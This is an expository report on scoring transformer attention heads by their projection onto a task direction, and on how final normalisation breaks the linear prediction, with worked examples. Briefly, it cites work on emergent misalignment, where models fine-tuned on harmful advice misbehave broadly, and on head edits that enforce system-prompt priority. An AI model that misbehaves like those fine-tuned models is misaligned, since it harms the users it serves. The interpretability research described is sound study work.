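# Scoring attention heads by their projection onto a task direction, and where the linear approximation fails

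## Attention heads, the residual stream and directions in it

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It has a few dozen layers, each containing several attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A large model can have thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, often want to know which heads matter for a given task, such as recalling a fact.

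Every attention head produces a vector, and the model adds all these vectors together. A head's projection score measures how far its vector points along a direction chosen to represent the task, and it takes little compute to calculate. Many people use this score to predict that strengthening a high-scoring head should give more of the behaviour and removing it should give less. Knowing exactly what a head adds, and what the model does with the sum afterwards, helps show when that prediction is reliable.

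### The residual stream

The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. Some models also add a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is a list of *d* numbers for each position in the text, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. This list is the starting value of the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer can't overwrite what is already in the stream, but it can cancel part of it by adding that part's negative.

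Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers. If $x^{l}$ is the stream at one position after layer *l*, $a^{l,h}$ the vector that head *h* adds, and $m^{l}$ the vector that the MLP adds, then

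$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h a^{l,h} + m^{l}.$$

This additive view goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic. The paper treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to each other. It claims little novelty for the mathematics, much of which was implicit in earlier work, and its experiments cover only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) use the same form for the layer update in full-sized models.

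### What one head does

Suppose a single head is working at position *i* and the text so far is "The Colosseum is in the country of". The head has four learned weight matrices, usually written $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

It first decides where to look. From the stream at the current position ("of") it computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and from the stream at each position *j* up to and including the current one it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by their total, turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one:

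$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i.$$

These are the attention weights. Perhaps 0.8 of the weight lands on "Colosseum" and the rest is spread thinly over the other words.

Next the head gathers content. Each position supplies a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages these using the attention weights. The average is a short vector, often with only 64 or 128 entries. Finally the output matrix $W_O$ stretches it back to *d* entries, and the model adds the result to the stream at position *i*:

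$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

This last vector is the head output, and it is what the projection score measures. (In practice the head reads a normalised copy of the stream, for which see below.)

Textbooks usually describe the last step as stacking the short vectors from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplying it by one big output matrix, which is faster on real hardware. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's vector by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. Without this equivalence, it wouldn't be obvious that a single head has its own output in the stream.

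For fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream at the positions it attends to. But the weights come from a softmax of products of the stream with itself, so a change early in the network can make a later head attend to a different word.

### An exact sum of nonlinear terms

Apply the layer update over and over, from the first layer to the last, and the final residual stream at a position comes out as

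$$r = e + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l},$$

where *e* is the embedding. If a model has bias vectors (constants that a layer adds whatever the input), they count as further terms. The sum involves no approximation. It does require that the model normalise only the copy of the stream that each block reads and leave the stream itself alone. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, early transformers normalised at the output of each block, while modern ones consistently normalise before it.

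The terms in this equation add up exactly, but they are not independent, because each depends nonlinearly on the terms from earlier layers. Subtracting a head's term therefore may not predict the total after the head is deleted. Suppose that along some direction the embedding contributes 1, an early head contributes 2, and a later MLP contributes 3, for a total of 6. If the head is deleted, subtraction predicts 4. But the head's output was part of the MLP's input, and without it the MLP might contribute 4 instead of 3, making the total 5. The equation holds exactly in both runs, but the MLP's term is different.

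### From the stream to a prediction

To predict the next token, the model normalises the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore tend to work with the difference between two logits, or subtract the average logit first.

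Normalisation keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable. The two common versions are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector *x* with *d* entries and mean μ,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2},$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

γ is a vector of learned weights, β is a learned bias, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They suspected that subtracting the mean did little good, and dropping it gave comparable performance on a range of tasks while cutting running time by 7% to 64%. When the mean of *x* is zero, the two formulas give the same result.

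In both cases *s* is the normalisation scale, which is the length of the vector (after centring, for LayerNorm) divided by √*d*. If the whole stream doubles in length, the output of the normalisation stays the same, so the size of a head's output matters only relative to everything else in the sum.

Most of this machinery is harmless for anyone who wants to treat the model as a sum. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, the same for every input, so one can build it into the weights that come before it. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, work this out in general. Centre each column of a weight matrix and its outputs will always have zero mean; do this on every branch that feeds the stream and the sum has zero mean too, at which point RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing a single prediction.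 The learned weights γ and the bias β go the other way, into the matrix that comes next. For the final normalisation, the logit of token *w* becomes

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{r \cdot u_w}{s(r)} + b_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding column after multiplication by γ and centring, and $b_w$ is a constant that comes from β.

The remaining step, division by *s*(*r*), can't be folded into anything. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) contrast LayerNorm with batch normalisation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Batch normalisation, an older method, uses fixed averages after training and so reduces to a linear map, whereas LayerNorm has to compute its scale afresh for each vector. Since *s*(*r*) depends on the whole stream, each head slightly affects the number that divides every other head's contribution. A common shortcut is to freeze the scale at its original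 value while a head changes, which causes errors that this report discusses later.

### Why a direction can stand for a task

In the logit formula, the vector $u_w$ gives the direction in which the stream must move to raise the logit of token *w*. For a choice between two answers, the difference $u_w - u_{w'}$ gives the direction that raises the logit of *w* relative to that of *w'*. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used such directions to study factual recall in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. On the Colosseum prompt, the relevant direction is that of "Italy". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and push towards several things associated with it, including Rome and Italy. Other heads attend to "country" and push towards many countries, including Italy and Spain. Most of these components can't do the task alone, but together they make "Italy"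 the top answer because both groups push towards it.

The same arithmetic appears in a much smaller model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a network with one layer, two heads, no MLP, no normalisation and an eight-dimensional residual stream. It learned to read a sequence such as "John Mary John" and produce the name that occurs once, "Mary", with perfect accuracy. The first head's output lies closest to the sum of the two name directions (correct plus incorrect), and the second head's lies closest to their difference (correct minus incorrect). Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name and doubles the push towards the correct one. Adhikari notes that the split is imperfect because the second head's output also points somewhat along the sum.

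Many behaviours don't correspond to a single token, so their directions have to come from the model's activations. For sentiment, Ferrando and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to tell positive sentences from negative ones using internal vectors. If the classifier is linear, it uses only each vector's position along one direction, which can then represent sentiment. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that because all layers share one stream, a direction found at one layer can be compared with what heads write at others. However, later layers may not use the direction a classifier finds, whereas in the "Italy" case the model's weights guarantee that movement along $u_w$ feeds into a logit.

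### Changing a head and measuring what happens

The projection score requires no change to the model at all. Testing it does, and there are two effects that one might measure. The direct effect of a head is its influence on the output through the final residual stream alone, with every later head and MLP held at its original value. Baroni and colleagues compute it by subtracting the head output *a* from the final stream and taking the difference in logits:

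$$\text{direct effect} = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r - a).$$

Here the normalisation scale is recomputed for the shortened stream. The total effect is the change in output when the head changes and everything downstream responds. In the made-up example above, which ignores normalisation, the head's direct effect was 2 and its total effect was 1.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) use "direct effect" for a quantity that keeps the scale frozen, which makes it a projection score. From here on, this report instead uses the exact meaning that Baroni and colleagues give the term. The direct and total effects are equal when no component comes after the head, as in the last layer of models such as Pythia, where the heads and the MLP run in parallel and neither takes the other's output as input.

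Ablation means replacing a head output with something that carries no information about the current input. There are three usual replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros, which amounts to multiplying the head output by 0.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over some set of texts.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same head produced on a different, usually unrelated, text.

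The choice can matter because zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation across inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation and a model may never have processed a zero output from a head. Resampling inserts a vector that the head actually produces, but a single sample is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

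Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value on another input. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", we run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. We then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" to "Paris". Resample ablation is a special case in which the second input is arbitrary. With a carefully matched pair, patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that makes the answer a country behaves the same on both prompts, so patching misses it however important it is.

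## How a head's output is scored along a task direction

To score the heads of a model on a task, a researcher first picks a vector *t* with *d* entries to stand for the task. The next step is to run the model on a set of prompts and save every head output at the position of interest, usually the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. The projection score of head *h* is the dot product of its output with *t*, averaged over the *N* prompts:

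$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_h(x_n)\cdot t.$$

If the right answer differs between prompts, so does *t*. It is the direction for "Italy" when the prompt is about the Colosseum and for "France" when it is about the Eiffel Tower. One run per prompt gives the scores of all the heads, whereas ablation requires a separate run for each head, or 1,024 runs per prompt for Llama 3 8B.

When *t* comes from the unembedding matrix, the score is called direct logit attribution. Dividing the score by the normalisation scale, frozen at its original value, converts it to logits. The final residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all the heads, the MLPs and the embedding, so their scores add up exactly to the score of the whole stream.

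### A small example

Suppose the stream has only three dimensions, and the unembedding vectors are (4, 4, 1) for "Italy" and (1, 0, 1) for "Spain". The direction for "Italy rather than Spain" is their difference, (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Four made-up heads give these scores (ignoring normalisation):

| Head | Output | Length | Score for "Italy" | Score for "Italy" minus "Spain" | Cosine with the difference |
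|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 14 | 10 | 0.67 |
| B | (−1, −2, 2) | 3 | −10 | −11 | −0.73 |
| C | (4, −3, 12) | 13 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1 |

The dot product of head A's output with the difference is 2×3 + 1×4 + 2×0 = 10, so head A favours Italy. Head B favours Spain, so removing it should help Italy. Head C has by far the longest output, but it is orthogonal to the difference, so it favours neither country.

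Real models have many heads like B. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studies prompts where a factual answer competes with a counterfactual one, and scores each head on the difference between the two. Several heads push strongly towards the counterfactual answer, while just two heads supply 33% and 37% of the total push towards the factual one.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, searched for opposing heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt shows four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A when the pair sums to more than 7, and the model has to label a fifth pair. Wang scored each head's output along the direction of the correct label minus the wrong one, then subtracted the head's average score after shuffling the labels in the examples, which leaves only the part of the score that depends on those labels. A follow-up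 test of each head's direct path to the output separated "writers", which support the correct label, from "cancellers", which oppose it. Across six combinations of model and task, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero on new prompts raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six, which is consistent with their negative sign. But a head's sign can change with the task, as one group of cancellers supported the correct answer when the task was to give antonyms.

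Averaging over prompts can hide differences within one task. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, measured direct effects on multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, and found that they varied a lot with which letter was correct. A head that always pushes the output towards B will score well when B is right and badly otherwise, so its average on the correct-minus-wrong contrast may be close to zero over a balanced set of questions.

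### Choosing the direction

The simplest direction is the unembedding vector of one token. In the example, scoring along "Italy" alone ranks head C first with 16, ahead of head A with 14. But C also adds 16 to the logit of "Spain", so it doesn't favor "Italy" over "Spain". A head can even get a high single-token score by raising every logit equally, which changes no probabilities. The difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors is a safer direction because it cancels any amount added equally to both logits.

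Chughtai and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. A head that raises the logits of all countries together still gets credit, which is an advantage for their purposes. They criticise earlier work on sentences about John and Mary for relying on the logit difference between the two names, because it shows how the model picks the right name but not what makes it produce a name at all.

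When a task has more than two labels, there are several wrong answers to contrast with the right one. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, use the correct label *c* minus the mean of the others. For *K* labels this is

$$t = u_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\neq c} u_y = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(u_c - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average over all *K* labels. With two labels it reduces to the plain difference. Every wrong label counts equally, so a head that suppresses a label the model would never have chosen gets as much credit as one that suppresses the closest rival.

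Nur'aini and colleagues wanted a signed score because the method they were adapting ranks heads by the size of their contribution, so it can select heads that push against the correct label. They also projected an estimate of how far each head departs from its average behaviour, instead of the head's full output. In Llama-3.2-1B, they selected about 63 of the 512 heads. Mean-ablating these cut accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 53% of its original value, against 14% for random heads from outside the selection. The sign was less reliable in the 3B model, where ablating heads with negative scores cut accuracy by 31% when it should have raised it.

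Some behaviours show up over a whole response rather than in a particular token. For these, the usual direction is the model's average activation when it shows the behaviour minus its average activation when it doesn't. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. For each of 50 prompts, they took one misaligned and one aligned response, averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each, and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. They then averaged the 50 differences and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction.

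Haseeb and Tahir warn that such a direction may also encode differences in content or style. Their case calls for further caution because all the responses came from the model trained on medical advice, even those they used to find directions for two other models, trained on financial and sports advice. The choice of layer also limits which heads one can score. They took the direction from layer 23, so they could rank only the 368 heads in earlier layers.

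Each head can also have its own direction. For a steering experiment, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) uses the difference between a head's average outputs on two types of prompt as that head's direction. Scores along such directions don't add up across heads the way projections onto one shared direction do.

Other information takes up several directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a cluster of heads that writes each token's position into a 20-dimensional subspace. Removing that subspace from the heads' outputs raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0117, about ten times as much as removing a random subspace of the same size. The natural score for a subspace is the length of the head output's projection onto it. A length can't be negative, so this score doesn't distinguish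 heads like A from heads like B.

### Raw scores, unit directions and cosines

The dot product depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$a\cdot t = \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The raw score includes all of these factors. Scaling *t* to length 1 removes the second, the length of *t*. If every prompt uses the same direction, this divides all the scores by the same number, so the ranking of heads doesn't change. If the direction changes with the correct answer, the ranking can change, because answers with long unembedding vectors no longer count more in the average. Nur'aini and colleagues divide by the length of the direction, so their score is no longer in logits.

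A cosine also removes the length of the head output, which can change the heads' ranking even on a single prompt. In the example, head D points exactly along the difference and has a cosine of 1, while A has 0.67. But D's output is so short that it contributes only 2.5 to the logit difference, compared with 10 from A. The raw score is needed to predict what happens when a head changes. The cosine is more useful for measuring how specialised a head is.

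Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested whether both length and angle matter. They scored tokens rather than heads, and their target direction was the attention layer's own output rather than a task direction. They split a token's contribution into its attention weight, the length of its value vector (after the output matrix) relative to that of the layer's output, and the cosine between those two vectors. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and checked how well the model still predicted text. Attention weight alone was the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Adding length helped, and adding the cosine helped further. They concluded that angle matters more than length. They did not test whole heads against a task direction, but dropping either length or angle there looks risky.

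*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) scores a head by multiplying its projection onto the logit direction by the head's relative share of its layer's output. A raw projection already grows with the length of the head's output, so if the share does too, length affects the score twice.

Haseeb and Tahir rank heads by a different cosine, between the direction and the whole stream. They copy one head's output from the misaligned model into the original model, let the later layers recompute, and measure how much the cosine rises at layer 23. This isn't quite a projection score, because a head that adds a vector orthogonal to the direction can lower the cosine by making the stream longer without moving it along the direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three misaligned models. Copying the outputs of all five top heads at once produced between a fifth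 and a half of the full shift in cosine, depending on the model.

Dividing by the spread of the scores can make a small gap look large. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) took the difference between a head's average outputs on correct and wrong responses, and projected each output onto it. Heads were then ranked by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group means divided by the typical spread within the groups. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the top heads had a *d* above 1.3, which normally counts as a large effect. But the two average outputs pointed almost the same way, with cosines of 0.96 to 0.998, and Sadasivan attributed the large *d* to an unusually small spread. Near-parallel averages don't prove this on their own, since a large component common to both groups would also make them parallel. Still, *d* doesn't measure how large the gap is compared with the head's output.

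### Splitting the score by source token

A head output is a weighted sum over the earlier positions in the text, so its score splits into one term per position:

$$a_i\cdot t = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)\cdot t = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\; v_j\cdot(W_O^{\top}t).$$

The second form takes little compute. We map the direction back through the head's output matrix once, and then each token needs only a short dot product with its value vector. Adding up the terms for a span of text gives that span's contribution to the score.

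Chughtai and colleagues introduced the split to sort the heads that favour "Italy" by which part of the prompt that effect comes from. They call a head a subject head if "Colosseum" contributes more than ten times as much as "is in the country of" on average over such prompts, a relation head if the reverse holds, and a mixed head otherwise. They say the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, apply the split to conflicts between instructions. A chatbot's developer writes a system prompt, which should take priority over what the user asks. Suppose the system prompt asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin its answer with "Je". Zeng and colleagues use the unembedding vector of that predicted token as the direction, so they don't need to know the right answer. For each head they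 add up the terms from the system's instruction, $\phi_{\text{sys}}$, and those from the user's conflicting instruction, $\phi_{\text{user}}$. They flag the head if

$$\phi_{\text{user}} > \phi_{\text{sys}} + \epsilon,$$

where ε is a small threshold. In the flagged heads, they multiply the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25.

In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. Other choices of heads show how much the flagging matters:

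| Heads edited | Followed the system prompt | Answers that collapsed into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the split score | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those not flagged | 5.4% | 0.38% |
| Chosen with a gradient | 83.8% | 0.02% |

The heads that the rule leaves out seem to contribute almost nothing to the effect, and editing them too makes repetition 14 times as common. The gradient method also includes a head's influence through later layers, but it did no better than the simpler score. In this model, several heads share each set of value vectors. Zeng and colleagues edit a shared set if any of its heads meets the condition, so an edit can also change the output of heads that don't meet it.

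Looking only at where a head attends can mislead, as Wang's cancellers show. Compared with writers, they attend less to the labels in the examples and more to the punctuation between items. Yet for 20 of the 27 cancellers, the examples and the question account for more of the score than the punctuation and the start-of-text token do. A position with little attention can contribute a lot if its value vector points strongly along the direction. For the most negative canceller in each of the six settings, Wang also shuffled the value vectors among positions while keeping the attention weights fixed. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative score, so its push against the right answer depended heavily on which value vector was paired with which attention weight.

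The split is also limited because it tracks positions, not the origin of the information. By the middle layers, the vector at "country" may already contain facts that an earlier head copied there from "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of such copying and caution that the split could mislead in longer texts.

### Recognising the task and choosing the answer

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, such as film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". This is called in-context learning. It requires the model to identify those two words as the possible answers (task recognition) and to choose the one that fits a new review (task learning). Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

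By their account, Lieberum and colleagues had measured recognition by a head's summed score over all the labels, and learning by its score on the correct label. Yang and colleagues object that the choice of label words is partly arbitrary, since "favourable" and "unfavourable" would define the same task. They also object that a head which raises the correct label may raise the wrong ones just as much. So they use the whole subspace that the labels' unembedding vectors span. If *P* is the matrix that projects onto it and *y*\* is the correct label, their two scores are

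$$\text{recognition}_h = \lVert P a_h\rVert, \qquad \text{learning}_h = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\; a_h\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h\rVert}.$$

In the Italy and Spain example, head C has a recognition score of about 12.5 because nearly all of its output lies in the plane of the two countries. Its learning score is 0. Head A scores about 3 on recognition and 3.4 on learning.

The two formulas have some of the problems described above. The recognition score has no sign, so a head that pushed both countries down as hard as C pushes them up would also get 12.5. The learning score, like a cosine, ignores the size of the head's output, because the contrast between labels lies inside the subspace and dividing by the length of the projection cancels that size. As a result, tiny head D gets the highest learning score, 5.

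The experiments nonetheless separate recognition heads from learning heads quite clearly. Yang and colleagues used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and seven text classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. They ranked the heads using 50 prompts per dataset and ablated the top 3%, about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B. In that model, removing the top recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were among the allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of allowed labels by only about 10%, so the model mostly still gave an allowed label but more often chose the wrong one.

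As a second check, Yang and colleagues changed the examples. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no link between text and label to learn. Ablating the learning heads then made little difference, while ablating the recognition heads did as much damage as before. When they swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", ablating the learning heads raised accuracy, as one would expect if those heads had been following the false labels.

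Adding the recognition heads' outputs to the stream turns it towards the label subspace as a whole, while adding the learning heads' outputs turns it within the subspace, towards the correct label and away from the others. Yang and colleagues also added the outputs to prompts without examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised classification accuracy to about the level that examples give, and the learning heads' outputs did much less in most of the models. The learning heads usually worked better for writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no short list of allowed answers.

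A single direction doesn't pick out both recognition heads and learning heads. When Yang and colleagues ranked heads by their score on the correct label alone, they got mostly recognition heads. Removing true learning heads should leave the model guessing among the labels, but ablating these heads didn't. Scoring on the difference between labels can miss recognition heads instead, because a head that raises all the labels equally scores zero. In Adhikari's tiny two-head network, for example, one head's output lies along the sum of the two names. It would score close to zero on their difference, although it roughly doubles the correct name's lead over the four names that aren't in the prompt. Missing such heads matters more in the larger models, because recognition heads are the ones whose removal does the most damage.

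## What the score predicts when a head is rescaled

To find out when the projection score correctly predicts the effect of changing a head, multiply the head output *o* by a gain *g*. A gain of 1 leaves the head alone, 2 doubles it, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. The final residual stream *r* already contains *o* once, so if all later components keep their original outputs, the new stream is

$$r' = r + (g-1)\,o.$$

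Even with the later layers held fixed in this way, the prediction can fail because of the final normalisation.

### Without normalisation

Imagine a model that takes the dot product of the final stream with the task direction *t* and does nothing else. Its readout would change by

$$r'\cdot t - r\cdot t = (g-1)\,(o\cdot t),$$

which is exactly (*g* − 1) times the projection score. Doubling a head adds as much as removing it takes away, and inverting it costs twice as much as removing it. If several heads change at once, their changes add up. Head A in the earlier example scored 10 for "Italy" minus "Spain" and head B scored −11, so removing A and doubling B would lower the readout by 10 + 11 = 21.

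### Adding the final normalisation

A real model divides the stream by the normalisation scale before it reads anything off. Let *S* be the scale before the change and *S′* the scale after it. Define

$$L = \frac{r\cdot t}{S}, \qquad P = \frac{o\cdot t}{S}.$$

*L* is the original readout in logits, leaving out any constant bias, which the normalisation doesn't divide. *P* is the head's score in logits at the frozen scale. (The direction *t* already includes the learned weights γ, and for LayerNorm *r* and *o* are the centred vectors.) The new readout is

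$$L' = \frac{r\cdot t + (g-1)\,o\cdot t}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\bigl(L + (g-1)P\bigr),$$

and subtracting *L* gives the change:

$$L' - L = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,(g-1)P.$$

The first term appears because a change in the length of the stream rescales everything the other components wrote, and it has nothing to do with what the head wrote along *t*. The second term is the head's own change, measured at the new scale. Rushing and Nanda derive the same equation for resample ablation, with the difference between the scores of the new and old outputs in place of (*g* − 1)*P*.

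Freezing the scale means setting *S*/*S′* to 1, which leaves (*g* − 1)*P*, as in the model without normalisation. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that treating the standard deviation as a constant makes LayerNorm linear without changing the computed result. This is true of the unaltered model, but changing a head also changes the true standard deviation.

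For removal, *g* = 0 and the direct effect is *L* − *L′*. Subtracting it from the score gives the error of the frozen scale:

$$P - \text{direct effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(L-P).$$

So the error depends on how much the scale moves and on how much of the readout comes from everything else.

Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The new squared length is

$$\lVert r-o\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,r\cdot o + \lVert o\rVert^2,$$

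which is smaller than the old one whenever *r*·*o* is more than half of ‖*o*‖². Even a head at right angles to everything else in the stream meets this condition, because *r* contains *o* and so *r*·*o* equals ‖*o*‖². Only a head that points substantially against the rest of the stream makes it longer by leaving. Rushing and Nanda add that the outputs of different components tend to be correlated, especially when a head strongly supports the right token and other components probably do too. Their measurements in Pythia mostly show the scale falling, as this argument predicts. When it falls and *L* is larger than *P*, the score overstates the effect of removal.

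### How a scale change of two per cent can matter

Suppose a head has a score of 0.5 for "Italy", the logit of "Italy" is 15, and removing the head gives *S*/*S′* = 1.02. The error is 0.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 0.29, so the direct effect is 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. A 2% change in the scale is therefore enough to make the score more than twice the direct effect.

Suppose "Spain" has a logit of 12 and the head contributes nothing to it. Removing the head still raises that logit by 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, because shortening the stream amplifies everything that remains. "Italy" falls by 0.21 and "Spain" rises by 0.24, so the gap, originally 3, falls by 0.45. The score's error on this contrast is 0.02 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.05.

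The prediction is more accurate for the contrast because most of the amplification is common to both answers and cancels. Contrasts and centred logits also remove the arbitrary constant in a single logit, which the error formula would multiply by (*S*/*S′* − 1) with the rest of *L*. Rescaling still widens the gaps between tokens, much as a lower sampling temperature would. In Rushing and Nanda's example, two tokens are 10 logits apart, and a ratio of 1.02 changes the gap by 0.2. They consider this substantial because head scores above 1 already count as large in many models.

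The error can also give the score and the direct effect opposite signs. A head with a score of 0.2 for "Italy" and the same ratio has a direct effect of 1.02 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 15 = −0.096, so removing it raises the logit of "Italy" by about 0.1, even though its score is positive.

A ratio of 1.02 doesn't require an extreme head. If the head output is a tenth as long as the stream, a cosine of 0.24 between the two is enough. With those figures we can also work out what doubling the head does:

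| Readout | Change predicted by the score | Removing the head | Doubling the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" alone, *L* = 15 | −0.5 or +0.5 | −0.21 | +0.06 |
| "Italy" minus "Spain", *L* = 3 | −0.5 or +0.5 | −0.45 | +0.40 |

Doubling the head's output lengthens the stream, which shrinks the existing logit of 15 and cancels most of the gain. The single logit therefore changes by only about an eighth of what the score predicts. These numbers are invented, but errors of this size do occur. In GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues found an average gap about half the size of the average direct effect.

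### The slope at a gain of one

For a small change in gain, what matters is the slope of the readout at *g* = 1. As *g* rises from 1, the numerator *r*·*t* grows at the rate *o*·*t*, and the squared length of the stream grows at the rate 2*r*·*o*. The scale therefore grows at the relative rate *r*·*o*/‖*r*‖². For RMSNorm, the quotient rule gives

$$\left.\frac{dL}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = P - L\,\frac{r\cdot o}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

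The first term is the score. The second subtracts the effect of the head lengthening the stream, which is proportional to the whole readout. For the head in the table, *r*·*o*/‖*r*‖² is 0.024, so the slope is 0.13 for "Italy" alone and 0.43 for the contrast. Both slopes lie between the exact effects of removing and doubling the head.

A head can have a positive score and a slope of zero. Take a two-dimensional stream in which the head writes (1, 2), everything else adds up to (1, −2), and the direction is (1, 0). For simplicity, let the scale be the length of the stream. The total is (2, 0), which points exactly along the direction, so the readout is at its maximum of 1 and the slope is zero. The head's score is 0.5, but doubling the head gives (3, 2) and lowers the readout to 0.83, because its second component no longer just cancels the −2 but leaves a remainder of 2.

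Across all components, including the MLPs and the embedding, the scores add up to *L* and the slopes add up to zero. The shares *r*·*o*/‖*r*‖² sum to 1 because the outputs sum to *r*, so the second terms total *L* and cancel the first. The slopes must sum to zero because turning up every component by the same factor only lengthens the stream, and normalisation undoes that. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this a zero-sum dynamic, in which a component that grows reduces the weight of all the others.

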